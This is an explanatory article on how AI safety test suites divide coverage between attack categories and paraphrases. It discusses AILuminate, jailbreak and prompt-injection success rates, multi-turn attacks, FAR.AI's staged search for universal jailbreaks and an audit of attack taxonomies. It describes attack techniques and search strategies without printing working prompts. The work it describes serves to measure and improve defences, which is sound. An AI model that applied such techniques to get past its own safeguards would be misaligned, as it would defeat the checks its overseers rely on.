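# Attack categories versus paraphrases in AI safety test suites: how to divide coverage and read the results

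## What a safety test suite contains and why its prompt count can mislead

A safety test suite is a set of prompts, with a scoring rule, for measuring how often an AI language model produces harmful output. Developers train these models, which run chatbots, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. The training is imperfect, so models answer some harmful requests as written and others after the user disguises them. A tester therefore sends the model many such requests and counts how often it helps.

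Real decisions depend on that count. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry-wide suite of the same name, whose single overall grade is designed for people without technical training who must decide whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. In *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, MLCommons, the consortium behind the suite and a developer of AI benchmarks (standard tests), advertises 59,624 test prompts across the AILuminate family. Such a number can be a poor measure of how much the tests cover, because a single idea for an attack can fill one prompt or a thousand, but readers easily take it for one.

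### From prompt to score

A probe is a single test prompt or a scripted exchange of several turns, though AILuminate's safety test uses only single prompts. Every probe has a harm topic, which is what the attacker wants help with, and usually an attack technique, which is how the attacker presents the request so that the model will comply. Role-play and changing the language are both techniques. The rest of the probe is wording. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the request and the technique. An attack category is a group of attacks that share a topic, a technique or both, and that the designer expects to succeed or fail together.

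A test suite can cover many harm topics but few attack techniques, and adding more plain requests won't show how a model performs under attack. MLCommons has a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. This benchmark keeps the harm topics, or "hazard categories", from the plain safety test and adds adversarial prompts. Of 39 models, MLCommons found none that matched its plain-test score under attack. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several frontier models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on plain requests, but every model in the comparison did worse on jailbreaks.

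The tester sends the probe and records the response. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can bring a refusal on one try and help on the next. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, set it close to zero, which made their results easier to reproduce, but they acknowledged that models might give more unsafe responses at a higher setting. Testers can also send each prompt several times, which is called repeated sampling, but many don't because it multiplies the cost. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes that included part of AILuminate. The institutes reported a single run per language. They had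 first tried several runs in English, Japanese and Chinese to check that the overall results agreed, though overall results can agree even when the answers to particular prompts change from run to run.

Next, a judge scores each response as harmful or not. The judge can be a person, but with tens of thousands of responses it is usually another model applying written rules. Under AILuminate's rules for violent crime, for instance, a response may describe a crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one.

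A judge's errors can be large relative to the rate of unsafe responses it is used to measure. Vidgen and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a model built to flag unsafe text, on 560,170 responses from 13 models, and it flagged 4.8% of them. Human annotators then checked a sample of 1,320 responses. They found 358 of the 660 flagged responses unsafe, along with 88 of the 660 that Llama Guard had not flagged. If those proportions held for the full set, about 15% of responses would be unsafe, roughly three times the measured rate. This projection is crude because the sample was spread more evenly across models and hazards than the full set. Vidgen and colleagues considered Llama Guard accurate enough for a proof of concept. For AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues replaced it with a group of models tuned to miss as few harmful responses as possible, accepting more false alarms. They still name the judge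 as the largest source of error they have observed.

The score, called the attack success rate, is the number of probes that drew a harmful response divided by the total number of probes. AILuminate calculates its score in the same way and converts it into one of five grades. The top grade has a fixed limit of 0.1%, or 12 harmful responses in 12,000, while the other four are set by comparison with a reference system.

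### Four ways for a suite to grow

At the highest level, the designer adds a new attack category, with a harm topic or technique that the suite lacked. At the second level, the designer adds a new attack within an existing category, such as a different role-play scenario aimed at the same kind of fraud. At the third, the designer adds a new paraphrase of an attack already in the suite. At the lowest, the designer collects another response to an existing prompt.

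A paraphrase can show that a refusal depended on particular words, and a repeated response to the same prompt can show that it depended on chance. But both give more information about an attack that the suite already had. The fiftieth rewording of an old attack adds one to the prompt count, just as the first prompt in a new category does.

Some added prompts are hard to classify as either paraphrases or new attacks. A transformation is a systematic change of style, language or framing that keeps the request but may work on the model by a different mechanism. For example, a prompt translated into Hausa may behave like a new attack if the model's safety training was mostly in English, even though the request is the same.

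### 43,090 prompts from 725 fragments

The proof of concept that Vidgen and colleagues published in April 2024 contained 43,090 prompts, built from 725 sentence fragments that experts wrote by hand. Of these fragments, 550 named a harmful activity and 175 expressed a harmful viewpoint. Two other experts checked each one. Software then inserted the fragments into 32 templates to form full sentences, producing an average of about 59 prompts per fragment.

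The templates covered 13 types of interaction, so the prompts are not all strict paraphrases. Asking how to commit a crime is different from asking for approval of it or announcing a plan to commit it. Other templates changed only the grammar, for example by turning a question into a command. Vidgen and colleagues wanted the variations partly to test robustness, which is a fair reason, but they also conceded that the method "lacks diversity".

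Hazard categories with the same amount of expert-written content can have very different prompt counts. The experts wrote 100 fragments each on sex-related crimes and hate, but these became 2,050 prompts on sex-related crimes and 27,250 on hate, because the templates for hate also had slots for the names of protected groups. Swapping in different groups is useful, since a model may guard some groups better than others, but it left hate with 63% of the whole suite. A single attack success rate pooled across all the prompts would therefore have mostly reflected the results for hate. Vidgen and colleagues instead scored each hazard category separately and gave each model the worst of its seven grades.

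The suite had no prompts for six of the 13 hazard categories in its taxonomy. It also contained no jailbreaks, because its designers had chosen to imitate unsophisticated users. Its 43,090 probes therefore covered seven harm topics and practically no attack techniques. The designers told readers not to use the suite to assess the safety of any system.

Templates are only one source of repetition. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests popular with researchers, contains many near-duplicates.

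### AILuminate: fewer prompts, more topics

MLCommons launched the full version, AILuminate v1.0, in December 2024, as AIwire (2024) reported. It covers 12 hazard categories in three groups:

| Group | Hazard categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | intellectual property; defamation; nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy |
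| Contextual (harmful in some settings only) | specialized advice (election, financial, health, legal); sexual content |

The suite is usually said to contain 24,000 English prompts. Ghosh and colleagues confirm this figure, but it combines a practice set of 12,000 for developers with a hidden set of 12,000 for official grades. An official score therefore rests on 12,000 prompts, less than a third of the number in the proof of concept, though they cover 12 hazard categories instead of seven. Each set has exactly 1,000 prompts per category, so no single category can dominate the pooled score as hate could have in the earlier suite. The prompts also vary slightly more in technique. Some imitate a naive user who asks outright, and others imitate a user who knows enough to supply a misleading context. The suite still doesn't test expert attackers who adjust their approach after each refusal.

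People often describe these prompts as human-written, which is roughly right. Ghosh and colleagues call them "human-created". Three outside suppliers provided most of them. The suppliers had to submit novel prompts, but could include variants of a novel seed prompt if the variants were not essentially the same prompt. When they worked from seeds, they had to hand over their templates, and they had to record whether a language model had generated or translated any part of a prompt. MLCommons then checked the collection for diversity of meaning, among other things. All this probably makes AILuminate more varied, prompt for prompt, than its predecessor. However, Ghosh and colleagues do not say in their account of the prompts how many separate seeds were used for each thousand, so the 1,000 prompts on defamation could contain several hundred distinct attacks or a few dozen.

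MLCommons's pages differ on which version of AILuminate is current. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). The MLCommons FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, describes v1.1 with the same 12 hazard categories and the same two sets of 12,000 prompts per language. In mid-2026, the MLCommons overview page still offered the safety test as v1.0, next to a draft v0.5 of the jailbreak test. The English design has evidently not changed since the launch. A Chinese version exists as a v0.5 demo, which MLCommons's *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes as under development.

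The 59,624 prompts that MLCommons advertises cover this whole family, across languages and test types, and the page doesn't break down the total. Some of the prompts added with each new language may be translations, since suppliers could write prompts in English and translate them with a mix of software and human revision.

Other test suites are far smaller. The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark of July 2026 began with more than 42,000 submissions in eight languages, about as many prompts as the MLCommons proof of concept contained. Only 4,216 survived validation, as tech.africa reports in *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026). The published tallies list harm topics and techniques separately, and they show that role-play accounts for 12.9% of the tests, which the total alone would not reveal. DualChem, a benchmark from the company Scale AI and a US government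 testing centre, has 600 expert-curated questions on chemistry alone, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. AILuminate's official set has 12,000 prompts, but only 1,000 of them cover indiscriminate weapons, from nerve gas to nuclear bombs. The two suites test different things, since DualChem's questions are ambiguous and have legitimate uses, but DualChem may well cover dangerous chemistry in more depth than AILuminate does.

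### An illustrative suite

Suppose a suite has 1,000 prompts in 20 attack categories, and each category contains one attack in 50 different wordings. Without the paraphrases, the suite would have 20 prompts. These numbers are illustrative, as are all the results below.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 probes draw a harmful response, an attack success rate of 5%. If all 50 come from one category, that attack works however the attacker words it, and the other 19 fail. If two or three come from each category, every attack in the suite works occasionally. The success rate is the same in both cases, but the developer would have quite different repairs to make.

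Now suppose the designer can afford 50 more responses:

| How the designer spends them | Categories | Attacks | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack from a new category, in 50 wordings | 21 | 21 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| A second attack in an existing category, in 50 wordings | 20 | 21 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| 50 more paraphrases of an existing attack | 20 | 20 | 1,050 | 1,050 |
| A second response to each of 50 existing prompts | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

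An announcement of "1,050 prompts" would fit three of those four suites equally well.

The first of the designer's three decisions is how to divide a limited budget among new categories, new attacks, paraphrases and repeated responses. Software can produce 50 paraphrases in minutes, but to add a category, somebody has to think of an attack that nobody on the team had listed.

The designer must also decide what to publish. Outsiders can't check a suite they have never seen, but a developer who has the prompts can train a model to refuse those 20 attacks and little else. MLCommons keeps the official half of its prompts hidden to prevent this.

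If the model refuses all 1,000 probes, the tester knows that 20 attacks failed in 50 wordings each. A buyer will also want to know whether the model would refuse an attack that isn't in the suite, which this result can't establish.

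## Choosing what the suite should measure

The designer has to decide what the score should estimate before allocating the next 50 responses, because paraphrases are almost useless for some purposes and essential for others. At least five different quantities could be described as "how often the model fails".

| Quantity | Definition | What paraphrases add |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | The attack success rate for a stated mix of attacks | Little, once each attack has a few probes |
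| Worst-category rate | The failure rate in the attack category where the model does worst | Some precision within each category |
| Success within k attempts | The chance that an attacker gets at least one harmful response in k tries | A great deal, because they show whether trying again helps |
| Cost of a working attack | The money or time an attacker can expect to spend before finding an attack that works reliably | A check that the attack is reliable, but little help in finding it |
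| Difference between two models | The gap between their failure rates on the same probes | Little, unless the models react differently to wording |

AILuminate reports an average over 12 equally weighted hazard categories. Real misuse surely isn't spread evenly across those categories, and an average applies only to the mix of attacks used to compute it.

The worst-category rate is useful when attackers can choose the category. If the categories are techniques, anybody can switch to the one that works best, so the worst rate is close to what a determined attacker would achieve. If the categories are harm topics, the worst rate matters less, since a fraudster gains nothing from a model that fails on requests about nerve gas. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark reports the loss of safety under attack for each hazard as well as overall, so readers can look up the worst one.

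However, the highest of many noisy measured rates is usually higher than that category's true rate. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 5% in all 20 categories, and the tester sends 50 independent probes in each. There is a 54% chance that at least one category will have a measured rate of 12% or more.

### Equal averages, unequal threats

Two hypothetical models each fail on 1% of attempts overall. Every attack on Model A has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, independently of other attempts. Against Model B, 1% of attacks always succeed and the other 99% never do.

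Suppose an attacker picks one attack at random and sends it 100 times. Against Model A, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Against Model B, the chance is only 1%, because an attack that fails on the first attempt will fail on every later one.

A tester who sends 1,000 different attacks once each should expect about ten harmful responses from either model, so the results wouldn't tell the two apart. Sending more new attacks wouldn't help. The tester needs to retry the ten attacks that worked, say ten times each. Model A should then give about one harmful response in 100 probes, and Model B will give 100. This takes only 100 extra probes because it skips the 990 attacks that failed. Real models also have attacks that work half the time, and a single probe misses half of those, so a careful tester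 would retry some of the failures too.

The retries can repeat the original prompt or reword it. At a temperature near zero, a repeated prompt produces nearly the same response each time, so an attack that succeeded by luck can look reliable. Rewording the prompt adds variation. But a reworded attack may fail because the original depended on its exact wording, and an attacker who has that wording can still use it.

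An attacker who switches to a new random attack after each refusal has the same 63% chance of getting a harmful answer within 100 attempts against either model. But once the attacker finds an attack that works on Model B, they can use it every time and post it online, whereas each further harmful answer from Model A takes another 100 attempts on average. Model B is therefore not the safer model, though it is probably easier to repair because its developer can block particular attacks.

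The illustrative suite's 5% success rate is ambiguous in the same way. An attacker who makes ten attempts in one randomly chosen category has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once if a single category produced all the successes. The chance is 40% if the successes are spread evenly across categories and the attempts are independent. The designer can tell these cases apart by comparing results for the 50 wordings of each attack, but could not do so with a suite of 1,000 different attacks with one probe each.

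### Success within a fixed number of attempts

If each attack has its own chance p of working on one attempt, the chance that a randomly chosen attack works at least once in k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the attacks. This can't be calculated from the average of p alone.

Real models fall between the two extremes. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. So the first ten attempts went roughly as they would against Model A, but by the hundredth the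 attackers were evidently up against cases that hardly ever give way. (The match with the 63% in the invented example is a coincidence.)

Every model in a test can fail even when the average attack success rate is low. In a 2025 competition with the UK AI Security Institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). The average success rate was about 3.4%, but The Decoder reported that every model broke its own security rules at least once.

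On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks. For prompt injection, it reports how often a model is compromised within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica, the rates ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A 15-attack rate is closer to a real attacker's chance of success than a single-attempt rate, and it separates models that might all look fine on one attempt. On a similar measure, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5 a rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If the attempts were independent, the 15-attempt rate would be about 3%, so further attempts still added substantial risk, though less on average than the first.

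The tracker's figure doesn't show whether a successful attack was lucky or would work reliably. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the 15 attacks as different from one another, and Models A and B would both score 14% on such a set. Readers could tell the two models apart only if Gray Swan published the results of repeating or rewording the attacks that worked.

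A result for 15 attempts also doesn't show what would happen after 1,000, a realistic number for a system that reads strangers' emails all day. Gemini 4 Argon's failure rate of 2.3% within 15 attempts would grow to about 79% within 1,000 if the failures were spread evenly over all cases, but would stay at 2.3% if they all came from a few cases that always fail.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies it rates. It sells testing and protection, and Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the developers it serves. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also co-wrote Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a study of a public prompt-injection competition. Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps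 editorial control and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model nonetheless came last on prompt injection. Outright favouritism seems a smaller worry than the possibility that developers who buy Gray Swan's private testing may have trained their models against similar attacks.

### Comparing models

To compare two models, the tester should send both the same probes. Differences in how hard the attacks are to resist then affect both models, and much of that effect cancels when their results are compared. Only probes that one model fails and the other passes affect the comparison, so fifty paraphrases that both models refuse add nothing to it. For example, suppose one model fails 50 of 1,000 probes and the other fails 30, including 25 that the first also fails. The comparison then depends on the 25 probes that only the first model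 fails and the 5 that only the second fails.

The result may still hold for only one kind of attack. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report for the technology company Cisco, tested 15 closed models in two ways. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The models also faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks between them, in which the attacker could adapt over the course of a conversation. The rates for six of the models show how the order changed:

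| Model | Single-turn attack success rate | Multi-turn attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning scored almost the same on single prompts, but in multi-turn testing Nova was the best of all 15 models and Grok was the worst. Switching on Grok's reasoning mode halved its multi-turn rate, so a score applies to a model in a particular configuration.

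Cisco concludes that single-turn results are not a reliable proxy for what an adaptive attacker can do. The reversals support that conclusion, but they don't show how much of the change comes from the extra turns. An attacker who can continue a conversation can also stop after the first message, so extra turns alone shouldn't make an attacker less successful. Yet all three Nova models had much lower rates in the multi-turn test, so the two tests must have differed in their attacks or in how they counted success. One difference is that the multi-turn rate is per attack, and conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average. The chance of getting harmful output from a whole conversation could therefore be much higher than the rate in the table.

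The absolute rates are no guide to everyday use either. Cisco's team chose prompts partly because they had high success rates, and tested the models without the filters that a finished product may have. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that such guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". Cisco sells security products for AI systems and benefits when buyers worry about the models themselves. That is a reason to discount the word "collapse" in the report's subtitle, but less of a reason to doubt the comparison between models, since they all faced the same test.

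The Cisco data include too few attacks to identify each model's worst category. Most combinations of model and category had five multi-turn attacks, so the attack success rate could only be a multiple of 20%. Conley and Chang warn against treating these rates as stable estimates. Pooled across all 15 models, the rates ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder, which is enough to suggest which categories to test next.

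The model that attacks were developed against also affects a comparison. NIST, the US standards agency, helped analyse a Gray Swan competition and found that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. A suite of attacks developed against a weak model will therefore tend to make a strong model look more robust than it is.

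### The cost of finding a general attack

If testers can eventually break every model, the useful comparison is how much effort each one takes. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that every system tested had been vulnerable, but that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the effort in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine in more than 100 million valid ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that one experienced tester had put together. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which they define as combinations that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains (chemical,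 biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber).

Testing every combination on every request would have taken too many probes, so the researchers worked in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, and it had to succeed on half of them. Combinations that passed were tried on 24 new requests, again with half required, and those that passed again had to succeed on 75% of the full 72. Most combinations therefore used only a few probes, and the promising ones were tested repeatedly to tell reliable attacks from lucky ones.

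| Model | General attacks among 1,000 random combinations | General attacks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

These counts also show that an average means little unless readers know the mix of attacks behind it. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were general attacks, compared with 77% of the expert's. Both sets drew on the same pool of techniques, so only the selection differed.

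The average cost is the amount spent divided by the number of general attacks found. Timm and colleagues also calculated a second figure for an attacker who screens each combination on eight requests, confirms the survivors on about a hundred and stops at the first success:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before success × redundancy factor

The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful combinations share no techniques beyond those common to every candidate, and it grows as they overlap. Ten variants of one idea therefore count for less than ten separate ideas, which raises the estimated cost. This adjustment is debatable, because someone who draws combinations at random will find one of ten near-duplicates as quickly as one of ten unrelated attacks. The overlap matters more to the developer, who may be able to stop all ten near-duplicates with one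 fix.

The dollar figures are more useful for ranking models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, apparently by simple division. The second method gives $206, and an attacker who skipped the screening would pay $954. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, but they say the figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools.

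The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound from a search that found no successful attack, so it depends on the size of the search as well as the strength of the model. Grok 4.5 has the same bound in biology, where the search also found none. Timm and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's responses, because doing so at this scale would cost too much. Such attackers might succeed for less, or spend far more and still fail.

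A model with no general attacks can also still fail on many requests. If every combination worked on 40% of requests, the count by this definition would still be zero. The 75% bar is even harder to reach because Timm and colleagues' automatic judge missed 23.6% of the successful attacks that human reviewers identified, and a third of those in biology. If the misses fell evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%. This may partly explain why the cost estimates show no general attack in biology for any of the four models, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same method found ten on the older Grok 4.3.

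FAR.AI has a stake in the results, since it published them alongside a "Minimal Standard" for safeguards that it suggests governments could require in procurement. But it says that passing the standard doesn't certify a model as secure.

FAR.AI's hit rates give a rough idea of what the illustrative suite would miss. Suppose its 20 attacks were random combinations from FAR.AI's pool, each in 50 wordings. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's hit rate of 1.8%, there is about a 70% chance that none of the 20 would be a general attack. At Grok 4.5's rate of 6.3%, the chance is 27%. The suite could easily send 1,000 probes and find no general attacks, while 1,000 different combinations turned up 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 on Grok 4.5.

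## Listing attack categories and finding the gaps

A designer who wants more variety than 20 attacks in 50 wordings needs a list of what the suite could contain. A single list of headings such as fraud, weapons, role-play, Hausa and images works poorly, because a role-play request in Hausa for help with fraud belongs under three of them, and the list doesn't show which combinations the suite lacks.

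It works better to describe every attack along several dimensions:

| Dimension | Examples |
|---|---|
| Harm topic | fraud, weapons, self-harm |
| Technique | plain request, role-play, misleading context |
| Language | English, Hausa |
| Modality (the form in which the request arrives) | text, image, speech |
| Turns | single prompt, conversation |

Each combination of values is a cell, and the designer can mark the empty ones. A cell may be empty because the combination makes no sense, such as a spoken attack on a model that reads only text. It may also be empty because the designer ruled it out, because nobody has found such an attack yet, or because the suite lacks one that others have published. Recording the reason is useful because the designer can add a published attack immediately, but someone has to invent an unknown one first.

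The designer also has to merge listed attacks that are the same attack under different names. A practical test for any two is whether one fix would stop both. Transformations, such as translation, are still hard to classify.

### One suite, three coverage figures

Suppose the 20 categories in the illustrative suite are five harm topics crossed with four techniques, all tested with single prompts in English. The suite covers all 20 cells on the designer's list, or 100%. If a reviewer adds two more techniques to the list, the same prompts cover 20 of 30 cells, or 67%. If the reviewer also counts four languages and separates single prompts from conversations, there are 240 cells and the same prompts cover 8% of them.

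A coverage percentage means little without the list of attack categories used to calculate it, because a designer can raise the figure by omitting categories the suite doesn't test. This is harder to do with a list that someone else wrote.

### The audit of 2,521 attacks

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) built a list of attack categories from published research and checked six public benchmarks against it. They work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and so has some commercial interest in finding gaps.

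They started with 932 papers from 2023 to 2026 and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every named attack on a model in use, leaving out attacks that sabotage training. This produced 6,366 mentions. They then merged duplicates using software and more than 50 hand-made clusters of variant names, which left 2,521 groups. The most frequently mentioned attack had 29 names across 376 papers, so a designer who worked from the names alone could have added it to a test suite as 29 separate techniques.

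Next, Gemini sorted the groups into a taxonomy of 507 attack types. The researchers had written 106 of these types for attacks that no paper in the collection mentioned. Some merging went too far, and 60 types became catch-alls, each with ten or more distinct attacks. The largest contained 126 attacks that alter images, so a suite could test one of them, count the type as covered, and miss the other 125.

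Finally, the researchers placed the types in a matrix of 24 cells. The rows are the attacker's goals, and the columns are the defences that the attacks bypass. Persuasion, for example, bypasses a model's training to refuse, while obfuscation bypasses input filters. The numbers below are attack types, and "tested" marks the cells that at least one of the three main benchmarks covers.

| Attacker's aim | Overriding instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio or video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
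|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78, partly tested | 108, tested | 125, tested | 53, partly tested | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45, tested | 0 |
| Stealing information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0, tested | 13 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, a benchmark with 18 attack methods, covers four cells in the top row, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test models that use tools, and they cover two cells under indirect injection (prompt injection through outside data). Together, these three benchmarks cover at most six of 24 cells, or 25%. Three more benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) add no new cells.

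InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, so the claim by Iyer and colleagues that the three main benchmarks have "zero overlapping cells" holds only between HarmBench and the other two. The number of test cases in a benchmark doesn't indicate how many cells it covers or which ones. InjecAgent's designers made 1,054 cases by combining each of 62 attacker cases with each of 17 user cases, and all of them fall in those two cells.

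A cell in a matrix like this can be empty just because the classifier put its attacks in other cells. The cell for stealing information through indirect injection contains no attack types, yet two benchmarks test for such attacks. Iyer and colleagues also acknowledge that their collection includes attacks that disrupt a service through video, but under neighbouring cells.

The sorting was reasonably reliable at the level of cells. Two experts working separately put 86% of 115 sample attacks in the same cell, but agreed on the exact type for only 70%. The team mapped the benchmarks by hand, so Gemini's errors do not directly affect the tally of tested cells.

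A bigger limitation for a suite designer is that the matrix has no separate dimensions for harm topic, language or number of turns, so requests about fraud and nerve gas share the top row. A benchmark could fill a cell with English prompts on a single topic, so even 25% may overstate coverage for many purposes. The audit also left out private suites, which may cover cells that the public ones miss.

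### Whether every cell should count equally

The 25% figure gives each cell the same weight. If cells are weighted by their number of attack types, the same benchmarks cover about 80%, because they test the areas researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues prefer equal weights, arguing that the number of types reflects research attention and not danger. They're right, but equal weights are also a judgement about danger, and an odd one, because they count the single known type of disruption by obfuscation as much as 125 ways of using obfuscation to get harmful output combined.

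Which cells a suite should cover also depends on its purpose. A suite that measures harmful output needs only the top row, where HarmBench covers four of the six cells. One of the two it misses involves manipulating the model's internals, which users of a hosted chatbot can't normally do. The bottom row needs a different kind of test. In one published attack, models produced up to 46 times as much text as normal while still answering correctly, so a judge looking for harmful content would pass every answer. Whoever pays for the computing would want a test that measures cost and delay.

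Splitting the rows or columns further can raise the coverage percentage, although Iyer and colleagues claim it could only lower it. If someone split the top row into ten harm topics, and HarmBench tested each topic with all four of its techniques, the matrix would have 78 cells and the benchmarks would cover 42 of them, or 54%. The finding that none of the six benchmarks tests disruption of service still holds, because splitting that row doesn't add any tests to it.

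A more useful weight would combine how likely attackers are to use a cell with how much harm they could do there. Tool hijacking should have a weight of zero for a chatbot without tools, but it may need the highest weight for an agent that pays invoices. These weights are guesses, but if designers write them down and publish the matrix next to the percentage, other people can dispute them.

### Covering every pair

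Lists with several dimensions grow quickly. Five topics, six techniques, four languages and two turn modes make 5 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 240 combinations. Software testers often face the same problem. One solution is pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values to appear together in at least one test. For example, at least one test must combine fraud with role-play, and at least one must combine Hausa with multi-turn conversation, but these can be different tests.

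This takes at least 30 tests, because there are 5 × 6 = 30 pairs of topic and technique and each test covers only one. Thirty tests are also enough to cover all the other pairs. The designer can lay the tests out in a grid, with a row for each topic and a column for each technique, and fill in the four languages in rotation, starting each row one language later than the row above. Every row and column then contains all four languages. With a little care, the designer can also assign the two turn modes so that every topic, technique and language appears with both.

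Pairwise coverage needs fewer tests because it ignores combinations of three or more values. Suppose a model helps with fraud only when the attacker uses role-play in Hausa. There are 120 combinations of topic, technique and language, and 30 tests contain only 30 of them, so pairwise coverage would miss such a weakness three times out of four. The method suits software in which most faults depend on one or two settings. That assumption is riskier for language models because attackers deliberately combine techniques, as FAR.AI did in its search for general attacks.

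A single probe per combination can also miss an attack that works only some of the time. Each probe contains six pairs, so when one draws a harmful response, the tester needs further probes to find out which pair matters, if any single pair does.

The example suite's 1,000 prompts would be enough to test all 240 combinations four times each, and sending them would cost no more than sending 50 wordings of each of 20 attacks. The extra work is in writing 240 attacks that make sense, so pairwise coverage saves the most effort when each test needs skilled work, such as conducting a long conversation by hand.

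### Estimating what the list lacks

Pairwise tests can only combine values already on the list. To gauge how much the list is missing, a designer can use the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised for codebreaking in the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953.

The designer collects n attacks from a source, sorts them into categories and counts the categories that appear exactly once. If that count is f₁, the estimated chance that the next attack from the same source belongs to an unseen category is f₁/n. For example, if 12 categories appear exactly once in a sample of 300 attacks, the estimate is 12/300, or 4%.

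Twelve of the 300 attacks are each the only example of their category. If we held out each of the 300 attacks in turn and showed a designer the other 299, then in 12 of the 300 cases the held-out attack would belong to a category the designer hadn't seen.

The 4% measures a share of attacks, not the number of missing categories. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao, f₁²/(2f₂), gives a rough minimum for that number, where f₁ is the number of categories that appear once and f₂ is the number that appear twice. If six categories in the sample appeared twice, the formula would give a minimum of about 12 missing categories.

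With only 300 attacks the estimate is also very uncertain. A bound by McAllester and Ortiz, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates, limits the error for any distribution of categories:

error ≤ 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n), with probability at least 1 − γ

For n = 300 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 30 percentage points, so the true share could be as high as 34%. The bound allows for the worst case, and the usual error is probably much smaller. But to guarantee an error below five points, the designer would need to classify roughly 10,000 attacks.

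The estimate also depends on how categories are drawn. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies it to samples that software has grouped by wording rather than meaning. Paraphrases then stay in separate groups, which raises f₁, so the results are upper limits on novelty. In the illustrative suite, if the 20 categories have 50 prompts each, the estimate is 0% because no category appears exactly once. Counting every wording as its own category raises the estimate to 100%, because all 1,000 then appear exactly once.

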